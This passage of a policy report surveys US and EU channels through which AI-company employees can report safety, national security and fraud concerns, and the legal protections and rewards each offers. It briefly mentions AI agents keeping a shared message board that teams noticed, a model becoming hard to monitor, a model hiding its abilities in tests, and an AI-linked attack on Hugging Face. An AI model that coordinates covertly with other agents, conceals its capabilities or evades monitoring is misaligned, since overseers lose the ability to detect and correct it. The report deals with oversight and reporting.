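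Reports will be confidential and exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised annual report is due from January 1, 2028, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The office can also make rules, including rules for follow-up reports after an incident. This may be its biggest advantage over California's office, since it could ask for logs and explanations missing from the initial report. But New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could again fall below the threshold.

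### CAISI and other federal agencies

CAISI does not appear to have a procedure for taking reports from individual employees. An evaluator could still write to someone there, who would probably understand her better than anyone at a state office. CAISI could then look for the problem the next time the developer submitted a model. It could not demand the test log she described, though, and it might lose its access to future models if it pressed the company too hard about a leak.

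Confidentiality would also be uncertain. Anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy would probably keep the technical details and her name out of a public release. But CAISI is not a law enforcement agency, so it could not easily rely on the exemption that protects confidential sources in investigations.

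No other federal agency has an intake specifically for AI safety concerns. The Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures about dangers to public safety, but only from federal workers. The FBI accepts tips about crimes and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accepts reports of hacking, so an employee could have told either about the Hugging Face attack once it had begun. Neither is set up to assess a warning that a model has become hard to monitor. In its early 2027 report, the Super Intelligence Force could recommend creating an AI safety intake.

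### Members and committees of Congress

A single member of Congress can question a company, refer an employee's report to an agency or describe it in a floor speech, for which the Constitution protects members from lawsuits. The member cannot force the company to answer. According to Constantin, the House Democrats who wrote to Sam Altman in October about OpenAI's dismissals also asked him to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. Altman had no legal duty to do so.

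Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony. The majority party controls the committees, and Democrats will take over in both chambers when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Many House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the senior minority member's agreement. Democrats sound eager to use this power. Senator Ed Markey wrote on election night that someone would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, and the party's oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, Lau and colleagues report.

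If an employee's report identifies a test log, the committee can demand it, and the company cannot refuse simply because the log contains trade secrets. If the company refuses anyway, enforcement is slow. The House or Senate can refer it for criminal contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and a civil suit could take years. Most companies negotiate to avoid a public fight with Congress, so a committee has some influence even without a court order.

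An employee's legal protection may depend on whether she contacts Congress or Congress contacts her. LawAI and Tech Policy Press doubt that a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53, so an unsolicited letter may not be a protected disclosure. California's general whistleblower law protects someone who testifies to a public body conducting an inquiry, if she reasonably believes that her information reveals a violation. A committee can also help a willing witness by subpoenaing her, because a company would find it harder to sue her for answering questions she was legally required to answer.

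No general law obliges a member of Congress to keep a whistleblower's name secret, although congressional offices are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The House has an Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which trains members' staff to handle whistleblower reports but does not investigate them. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to assess AI failures quickly using its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. The caucus could be well placed to understand an employee's report, but it cannot issue subpoenas.

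AI employees have taken safety concerns to Congress. In September 2024, William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that there had been long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders had direct knowledge, and an investigator could have checked his claim. But the subcommittee had no technical agency it could ask to do so, and Congress passed no law in response.

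### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models. It accepts anonymous reports, and officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who sent the report. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, who co-wrote the analysis of the federal whistleblower bill by Gitau and colleagues, advised on the tool. Their biographical notes describe it as the world's first specialised AI whistleblowing channel.

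A US employee could use the EU AI Office's reporting tool if her company offers a model in the European Union and she suspects a breach of the EU's AI Act. The act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. She could report that the company had hidden an incident or given the AI Office a false risk assessment. The tool would be less useful for a model that the company has only used internally, because most of the act's duties depend on placing a model on the European market.

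The AI Office has more power over frontier developers than any of the US recipients. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its orders bind US companies only in their European business, but few would want to give up that business.

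An employee takes a greater legal risk by reporting to EU authorities than to an American agency. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but someone who lives and works in California would have difficulty enforcing that protection against her employer. The US federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, but not to foreign ones. Sending technical details abroad could also raise export control problems, especially now that the Commerce Department has treated access to a model as an export. She would be safer describing what happened and when, without explaining how the model works.

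### Getting advice first

An employee seeks advice to work out whether she has a concern worth reporting and how to report it. She makes a disclosure when she gives someone information that her employer wants to keep private. A request for advice can become a disclosure within a sentence. For example, an engineer discloses nothing by asking an outside expert how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, but she makes a disclosure if she adds that her company's unreleased model failed such a test.

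A lawyer is the safest person for an employee to consult, because attorney-client privilege generally protects what she tells the lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, Koch's nonprofit, runs a Contact Hub that helps insiders find specialised lawyers, who often work for free. It also offers grants to support whistleblowers. Through its Third Opinion service, an insider can anonymously submit a technical question that contains no confidential information, and she and the initiative choose independent experts to answer it.

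Third Opinion could prevent both kinds of mistake. An expert might tell an engineer that an alarming result is a common artefact of testing, which would save an investigation, or that a result she had dismissed is serious. However, the expert can judge only what she describes, and she may have to leave out the most important detail. Experts who are not lawyers also generally have no legal privilege, so a court could order them to reveal what she told them. The initiative cannot make a company act, so an employee who has received good advice from it has still not warned anyone who can.

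The dismissals at OpenAI were partly a dispute over when asking outsiders for advice becomes disclosing secrets. Safety researchers routinely discuss methods with colleagues elsewhere, and a general question can reveal a secret if the listener knows what the researcher is working on. Any rules a company publishes on outside contacts would be clearer with examples of questions staff may ask.

### The press

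Newspapers have had more visible influence on AI companies and politicians than any official channel. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said he had read all of it. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Democrats called for new restrictions on AI in November, the day after Axios described employees' fears about unreleased models. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year, according to IBTimes UK.

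Legal protection is weakest for an employee who takes a concern to a journalist. The main whistleblower statutes that cover AI employees do not protect a first report to a journalist, and the First Amendment does not stop a private company from dismissing someone for what she says. Federal labour law protects many employees who speak out together about their own working conditions, but a danger to the public is usually not a working condition. California's shield law lets journalists refuse to name their sources without facing contempt, and there is no federal equivalent. Even in California, the company can still search its own systems to find out who opened a document.

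A journalist cannot demand a test log or inspect a model, and an editor may cut details that an expert would need to check the story because those details could identify the source. The press is therefore better at making executives and legislators pay attention than at establishing whether a particular model is dangerous. If an employee has already reported the concern to an agency and officials have failed to act, the employee can point reporters to that report, but this would not make the conversation with the reporter a protected disclosure.

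### Channels that only store warnings

A fair objection is that an office without technical staff or powers will file an employee's warning and do nothing. The employee would take a serious risk for no benefit, and legislators may believe they have solved the problem. California has come close to this. Its emergency office can receive a warning about an unreleased model but cannot order a test of it, and LawAI says both state offices need access to specialist expertise.

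Stored warnings still have some value. Different teams at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board in May and June but didn't put the facts together. An outside office that had heard from both could have made the connection. A dated report also makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had warned it. But the office has to read the reports closely, not just count them, to see that two describe the same problem.

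Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued that handling reports properly may matter even more than protecting the people who make them. They proposed a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on their information. Without a clear chain of command, they warned, officials may underuse or ignore critical information. They also thought companies would benefit, because trade secrets would go to people trained to protect them. SB 53 adopted part of this proposal by opening the existing hotline to AI employees, but it did not create a specialist office to handle their reports.

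Aviation offers some evidence that a reporting office can be useful without powers of its own. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send around 100,000 reports a year to a confidential system run by NASA. Experienced aviation staff read the reports, remove the names and issue alerts about hazards. NASA cannot ground an aircraft, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which pays for the system, can. The FAA also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, which gives them a reason to report. Sources would be harder to protect in an AI version, because a description of one unusual test could identify the team that ran it.

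An independent ombudsperson could help with that difficulty. This official would know the employee's identity, pass her questions to the company or an agency without naming her, and tell her the outcome. The ombudsperson would need at least a few staff who can read an evaluation log, and the right to ask the company for it. California could hire such staff now and share them between its two offices. The attorney general can already subpoena records when investigating a possible violation, but when a model is dangerous and no law appears to have been broken, the Legislature would have to give someone the power to demand records.

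## Where an employee can report a national security concern

For most national security concerns, an AI employee has better-established places to report than she does for AI safety concerns. These include federal agencies with trained investigators who can demand a company's records. But each agency handles particular offences, so she first has to work out what kind of concern she has.

| Concern | Main recipient | What the recipient can do | Federal protection from retaliation | Reward |
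|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of controlled chips or technology | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Investigate, fine, restrict exports | None specific to export controls | None yet |
| Theft of model weights, or foreign infiltration | FBI | Investigate; the Justice Department can prosecute | Retaliating for a truthful tip is a crime, but the employee cannot sue under that law | None |
| Misconduct on a defence contract | Defense Department's inspector general | Investigate and subpoena documents | Strong, with gaps for intelligence work | Only through a False Claims Act suit |
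| A model capability that could help an attacker | No agency with a clear duty | Varies | None specific to AI | None |

### Smuggled chips

Suppose a saleswoman at a server maker notices that a customer in Malaysia has ordered far more AI chips than its building could power. The surplus may be going to China, which US export controls are meant to prevent. Under the regulation reproduced in BIS's *Reporting of violations*, a person who learns of an export violation "may notify" the bureau, so she has no general duty to report it. But she could break the law herself if she knowingly helps with an illegal export.

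Tipsters can submit BIS's *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form* anonymously, although BIS warns that it may be unable to investigate an anonymous tip with too little detail. Those who identify themselves can ask the bureau to limit who sees their names internally. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes tipsters' identities confidential, and people generally cannot obtain them through freedom of information requests. This is a firmer assurance of confidentiality than an employee would get from CAISI.

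The act does not prohibit her employer from punishing her. California's general whistleblower statute does, because an illegal export violates a federal regulation. In a state with weak employment law, such as Texas, she would rely mainly on her employer never finding out that she made the report.

### Who pays for tips

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs a reward programme that does not cover chip smuggling, though it is easy to mistake for one that does. FinCEN's *Whistleblower Program* lists four statutes, on money laundering, emergency economic powers, trading with the enemy and drug kingpins. These include the main laws behind US sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular countries, companies and people. The Export Control Reform Act is not on the list, and Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering*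 (2026) confirms that the programme excludes violations of Commerce's export controls.

FinCEN accepts sanctions tips but has not begun paying awards for them either. It will process awards only after it finalises a rule it proposed on April 1, 2026, which it had not done by November 30, according to Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026). A successful whistleblower would then receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceeded $1 million. FinCEN estimates that it gets about 87 submissions a year, while the SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025.

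A chip smuggling tip could still earn an award if the same conduct also broke sanctions. Under the proposal in FinCEN's *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026), the Treasury or Justice Department would first have to win a case under one of the four statutes. A penalty that another agency imposed because of the same tip could count as a "related action". Without the sanctions case, a BIS fine of any size would earn the whistleblower nothing from FinCEN. FinCEN could still pass the tip to BIS under the proposed rule, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

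FinCEN's proposal would also require compliance staff, auditors and directors, the people most likely to notice a violation, to wait 120 days after learning something before giving it to FinCEN, or lose their eligibility for an award. The delay gives companies time to investigate and report violations themselves, which is reasonable for a bookkeeping problem, but a smuggler could move many chips in four months. The waiting period would not affect protection from retaliation, which the underlying statute gives even to people who cannot receive an award.

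The Justice Department has a separate pilot program that pays whistleblowers, which it widened in 2025 to cover corporate sanctions offences, according to Paul, Weiss' *Race to Report*. In October 2026 it also began offering $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges. Those early payments initially cover only fraud in healthcare and certain federal benefits, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026).

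A bill in Congress, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would close the gap for chips by creating a reward programme at BIS. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty and protect them from retaliation, according to Lawfare. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction, so an illegal $100 million shipment could bring a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. A single fine of that size could exceed BIS's entire fiscal year 2025 budget of $191 million, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*.

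Those sums depend on BIS collecting the fine, and a shell company in another country may have no money left by the time officials find it. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, also cites an anonymous tip as a sign that insiders are willing to come forward. The tip led Singapore to arrest three people in March 2025 over $390 million of AI servers. IAPS may be right, but nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the tipster was an insider, and the tipster apparently came forward without the proposed American reward.

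The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version on April 22, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but the full House had apparently not voted by early December. The Senate's annual defence bill contains three other chip measures, named in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but not the reward programme. Unless the House passes the bill or negotiators add the programme to the defence bill before January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

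### How the Megaspeed case moved

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, bought around $2 billion of Nvidia's technology after splitting from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. US officials suspect it helped restricted chips reach China. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint Commerce and Justice statement described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. In June 2025, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Such handovers are normal because BIS can impose civil penalties but only Justice can prosecute.

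The timing and reason for the handover are less clear. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to Justice in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The sequence suggests that the lawyers may have caused the move, but does not prove it.

A Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large chip shipments for eight months after the company went on the "no sell" list, according to a Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says Commerce had given permission. On November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the inspection, Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The joint statement, released six days earlier, announced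 no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, according to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Nobody has said publicly who first noticed the problem. The two departments credit "proactive monitoring", according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, which could mean shipping records, intelligence or a tip. An Arabic summary of the Times' 2025 reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, reports that a BIS official visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in September 2024 because of suspicions about how much the company was buying, and that officials worried some of the equipment was still in its boxes. Either an analyst in Washington or a saleswoman at a supplier could have spotted those purchases, so the case isn't evidence for or against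 the claim that employees detect risks first.

A tipster might learn little about what became of her report. Anyone who wrote to BIS in 2024, for example, would have waited until November 2026 for the government to confirm publicly that there was a criminal investigation.

### Stolen weights and foreign infiltration

Copying a model's weights without permission can be theft of a trade secret. It becomes economic espionage if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. The FBI investigates both crimes, and the Justice Department's National Security Division helps prosecute the espionage cases. People can send the FBI a tip online, by phone or through a local field office without giving their names.

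Colleagues sometimes have evidence that security software misses. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not detect suspicious uploads until December 2023. While Ding was in China that month, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. That employee knew something was odd but may not have known how serious it was.

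A developer whose model weights are stolen is a victim, so its managers should welcome an employee's warning. They may be less willing to tell anyone outside the company, especially just before a stock market listing, and they have no general duty to tell the government. California counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt as a result. An employee may therefore be the FBI's only source of information about a theft that the company has decided not to disclose.

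California protects this kind of report better than New York does, while the reverse is true for reports about dangerous models. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports of crimes, and a state appeals court held in 2013 that this includes crimes committed by someone other than the employer. New York's statute protects reports about an "activity, policy or practice of the employer", which probably does not include a theft from the employer. A New York engineer would have a better claim if she reported that her company was illegally hiding the theft.

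A federal criminal law also applies in every state. Anyone who deliberately harms a person's livelihood for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal crime faces up to ten years in prison. But an employee cannot bring the case herself, and prosecutors rarely do. The law also does not help someone who warns that weak security would make a theft easy. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's "AI security vulnerability" provision would cover that kind of report.

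Reports of infiltration can also seriously harm innocent people. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022, after several prosecutions of academics failed and critics accused it of casting suspicion on researchers of Chinese origin. A useful report describes what a colleague did, such as downloading files he had no reason to open, and does not treat his nationality or family abroad as evidence.

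### Misconduct on a defence contract

In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, to use their AI systems on highly classified networks (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If employees on these projects discover that their company has faked a test result or charged for work it never did, they can report it to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who investigates fraud, waste and abuse in its programmes.

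Inspectors general can subpoena a contractor's documents and refer crimes to the Justice Department. They cannot order a company to repair a model, but the officials who manage the contract can withhold payment or end the contract. Inspectors general have seemed less independent since January 2025, when Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. An employee reporting a company with close ties to the White House might reasonably worry about this loss of independence.

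Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, which protects defence contractors' employees, is among the strongest legal protections available to AI workers. It covers reports of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority and violations of law related to a defence contract. It also covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and does not explicitly require the danger to arise from the contract. An evaluator at a defence contractor could therefore argue that federal law protects her when she reports a dangerous commercial model, even if nobody has broken a law. A court might well require some connection to the government's work, but the argument deserves more attention than it gets because many frontier developers now work for the Pentagon.

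An employee of a defense contractor can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the Justice Department, an official who oversees the contract, or a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct, but the list does not include CAISI. If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the inspector general, who investigates. The Defense Department can then order the company to reinstate her and pay her losses. If the department refuses, or has done nothing after 210 days, she can sue the company. A similar law covers contractors at civilian agencies.

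The statute has two gaps that matter for AI companies. First, it is uncertain whether the statute covers "other transaction" agreements, which are legally different from ordinary procurement contracts. The Pentagon often uses these agreements to buy prototypes, and it used one for a $200 million award to OpenAI in 2025. Second, the statute excludes reports about the work of intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency. Another law protects employees of those agencies' contractors, but it covers reports to a narrower set of recipients and gives employees no comparable right to sue.

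These channels don't help somewho objects to military work as such. Lau and Frame report that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to refuse the classified deal. They worried that the deal's broad wording left few enforceable limits on how the military could use Google's AI. Their policy argument is serious, but an inspector general would have no misconduct to investigate.

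### A model that could help an attacker

An evaluator who finds that a new model is very good at breaking into power grids has a national security concern but no suspect to report. The FBI has specialists in weapons of mass destruction at its field offices who would want to hear about a user trying to make a nerve agent, but they would have much less to do if a model could help make one and no user had tried. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency takes reports of software flaws, but a model's ability to find flaws in other software is not a flaw in the model.

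CAISI could understand an employee's report, and the National Security Agency could probably understand the cyber part. Neither has a clear duty to accept a report from an individual employee or to act on it. The June executive order left early access for the government voluntary, although Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said during the drafting that "it would be insane" not to give it to intelligence agencies. Giving the agencies early access would still not give employees a way to report concerns to them.

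Officials have responded to warnings about capabilities when companies raised them. Anthropic briefed senior officials in April 2026 on its Mythos model's hacking abilities, which increased their interest in reviewing models before release, according to Lau and Frame. The export order against Anthropic in June followed another company's warning about weak safeguards. Both warnings apparently went straight to senior officials. An evaluator with the same information but no contacts would have to rely on someone forwarding her email.

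For now, an employee's best choice depends mainly on where she is protected. In California, if SB 53 covers her, she could write to CAISI and send the same report to the state's attorney general. Congress could help at little expense by naming one federal office to receive such reports and requiring it to reply. It would be much harder for Congress to agree on giving that office the power to act on them.

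### Classified and export-controlled information

A frontier developer's secrets are usually not classified, because classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The weights of a commercial model are normally a trade secret, however dangerous they are. But an engineer on a Pentagon project might learn classified facts, such as how the military uses the model or what weakness the military found in it. She may share these only with people who have both the right clearance and a need to know.

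An employee whose concern involves classified information cannot type the details into a web form, leave them on a hotline or give them to a lawyer who lacks a security clearance. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees have secure ways to receive them. Her first message should say only that she has a concern involving classified information and needs a secure way to explain it. Her employer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop her from telling investigators about waste, fraud or abuse on a federal contract, but she must still follow the government's secrecy rules.

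Export-controlled information is different because the recipient's nationality and location matter. An engineer can generally give controlled technical details to a US official in the United States. Giving the same details to a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States, so she needs to be careful with outside experts, foreign regulators and international newsrooms.

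An employee who tells a reporter an ordinary business secret risks her job, a lawsuit and possibly prosecution for trade secret theft. If the information is classified, the main risk is prison. Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years for sending one classified report to a news site. Courts have not let defendants in such cases argue that the public needed to know. The air marshal's 2015 win at the Supreme Court is a poor guide here, because he was a federal employee and the information he gave a reporter was not classified.

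### If an engineer suspects that someone copied the weights

An engineer at a San Francisco company with a defence contract might see in a log that, at two in the morning, 800 gigabytes left a cluster holding an unreleased model's weights. The data went to a server she can't find on the company's list of approved machines. The transfer could be a theft, or a backup that another team forgot to register.

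1. **Write down what she saw.** She notes the time, the log's location and why the transfer looked wrong. She should not copy the weights or log in to the strange server to check, because either could break the law and give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss her. Her notes have no special protection, so she keeps confidential details in the company's systems.

2. **Tell the security team that day.** They can cut the connection, which no agency could do as quickly. California's general whistleblower statute protects this report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the transfer was a crime. If she suspects the security team itself, she should skip this step.

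3. **Call a lawyer.** Privilege generally covers the conversation, and the lawyer can help her decide whether she has reasonable cause and keep unnecessary secrets out of the next report.

4. **Go to the FBI if the company stalls.** California does not require her to wait for her employer, and she should not wait long, since logs can disappear within days. The state statute protects the report, and the federal immunity for trade secrets covers details she gives in confidence to report a suspected crime. She can expect no reward and perhaps no news.

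5. **Tell BIS if the server is abroad or a foreign national had access.** The bureau will keep her name confidential, but it may have no case. It said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, so the answer may depend on whether it has placed separate controls on this one.

6. **Tell the Defense Department's inspector general if the theft affects the contract.** Contractors that hold certain sensitive defence information must report a cyber incident affecting it within 72 hours. If the company has missed that deadline, she has a violation to report, and section 4701 protects her if the agreement is one it covers.

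7. **Treat the press as a last resort.** None of the protections in the earlier steps covers a first report to a journalist. A story could also warn the thief before investigators have secured the server.

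## Where an employee can report consumer or investor fraud

In most of the United States, a company can legally sell an AI model without testing whether it can help someone make a weapon. But if the company tells customers or investors that the model passed such tests when nobody ran them, it may be committing fraud. Fraud law therefore applies to some safety failures that no safety rule covers.

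An employee's report that her company made a false statement usually concerns a violation of law, so California's general whistleblower statute can protect her even if she is not on the safety staff and the danger is far from catastrophic. The agencies that take fraud reports can demand documents, and some reports can earn her money. However, fraud investigators mainly want to know what the company said and may have little interest in the model itself.

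### Deceiving consumers

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it says that tests prove something, it must have those tests. A boast like "we take safety seriously" is generally too vague to count as deceptive.

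Anyone can file a report at ReportFraud.ftc.gov. The form is designed mainly for people who have lost money to a scam, and the FTC's database received more than six million reports in 2024, so an engineer's account of a missing safety test could easily go unnoticed. She would do better to have a lawyer contact the FTC's consumer protection staff directly.

The FTC pays no awards for tips about consumer fraud, and the FTC Act does not forbid an employer from punishing an employee for sending one. Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in 2021 that would have added both awards and protection, but Congress did not pass it. For now, an employee has to rely on state law, which in California and New York protects a report to the FTC if she reasonably believes the company's claim is illegal.

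The FTC has brought several cases over what companies said about their AI products.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | It advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer | $193,000 and a ban on unsupported claims (2025) |
| Evolv | It exaggerated how well its AI scanners detected weapons in schools | Some schools could cancel their contracts (2024) |
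| IntelliVision | It lacked evidence that its facial recognition was free of racial and gender bias | Ban on unsupported claims (2025) |
| accessiBe | It falsely said its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | $1 million (2025) |
| Workado | It claimed 98% accuracy for an AI text detector that scored 53% in an independent test | Ban on unsupported claims (2025) |
| Rytr | Its writing tool could produce fake customer reviews | Order in 2024, which the FTC cancelled in December 2025 |

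The Rytr case differs from the others because the FTC objected mainly to what customers could do with the product. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the FTC brought it. After he became chairman, the FTC cancelled the order, saying the complaint had not shown a violation and the order burdened AI innovation. The FTC began the Workado case while Ferguson was chairman. It therefore now seems likely to be more receptive to an employee's evidence that her company lied about a test than to evidence that its model is easy to misuse.

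None of these companies was a frontier developer, and the penalties were small. But IntelliVision and Workado faced enforcement action for claiming more than their test results supported, and a dishonest frontier developer might do something similar.

### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened an investigation into AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. On October 14, the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, some marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, and that it plans to seek testimony from top executives. The demands compel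 testimony only to the FTC, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that the agency could make the companies testify before Congress.

The request for both marketing materials and incident records suggests that investigators are comparing what the companies promised with what happened. An employee could help. Suppose her company told customers that it monitors all its models, but she knows it left monitoring off during hacking tests. Investigators might need months to find the relevant log among the documents the company hands over, but she could tell them which log to look for.

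The inquiry also covers METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC could demand METR's notes of what employees told its researchers, which might make some employees more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. As of October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). The FTC appears to have announced no charges since.

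### Tips to the SEC

An employee can report investor fraud to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected.

An employee files a tip, known as a TCR (tip, complaint or referral), on the SEC's website or on a paper form. She can stay anonymous and still qualify for an award, but only if a lawyer files for her. The lawyer keeps a copy of the form that she has signed under penalty of perjury, and she must tell the SEC who she is before it pays her. This protects her from a careless leak better than most channels for reporting a safety concern.

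An employee who acts quickly usually does better under the SEC's rules. The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the maximum 30% when the award would be no more than $5 million, unless she took part in the fraud, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. It reduced eight awards for delay in fiscal year 2025. Reporting internally first can raise her percentage, and if she then goes to the SEC within 120 days, it treats her tip as filed on the day she told the company.

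An employee can lose her eligibility for an SEC award if she reports only after the SEC, or certain other authorities, have questioned her about the same subject, because SEC rules do not count that tip as voluntary. A call to her from an FTC investigator might therefore disqualify her, though an FTC demand addressed to her employer should not. Compliance staff, auditors and directors face extra restrictions on awards, so a safety evaluator would probably want a lawyer's opinion on whether her job counts as compliance.

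Luskin mentions only publicly traded companies and those registered with the SEC when she describes how AI employees could use the Dodd-Frank Act. The antifraud rules also cover a private developer when it raises money from venture capital funds or pays its staff in shares.

Theranos, a blood-testing company, was private when it raised more than $700 million on false claims about its technology. In 2018 the SEC charged the company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, who paid a $500,000 penalty. In her criminal trial, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, although patients had received unreliable test results.

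### What the SEC has done about false AI claims

In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had falsely said its AI used clients' data to choose investments. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC imposed no penalty, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

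In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $42 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. According to prosecutors, workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

A whistleblower would have earned nothing from the Delphia, Global Predictions or Presto cases, because none brought sanctions above $1 million. A false claim about a frontier developer's safety could lead to a much larger case, since investors have put billions of dollars into these companies. But the SEC would have to show that the investors cared about safety, and the company's lawyers would argue that a fund that bought shares for revenue growth might have bought them anyway.

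### The odds of an award

The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up from about $60 million to 48 people the year before (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The average award roughly doubled to $2.4 million, but that average is misleading. Three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded by early August, while 14 had each received less than $500,000 (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). Each of those 14 awards was less than the median annual pay for an engineer at Anthropic.

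Two law firms have drawn different conclusions from the year's SEC whistleblower awards, in articles that also advertise for clients. Smoak, writing for one firm, thinks the agency has become stingier. The other firm's article, Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026), urges people to come forward now. Its best evidence is an award of more than $50 million in April for a tip that led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors.

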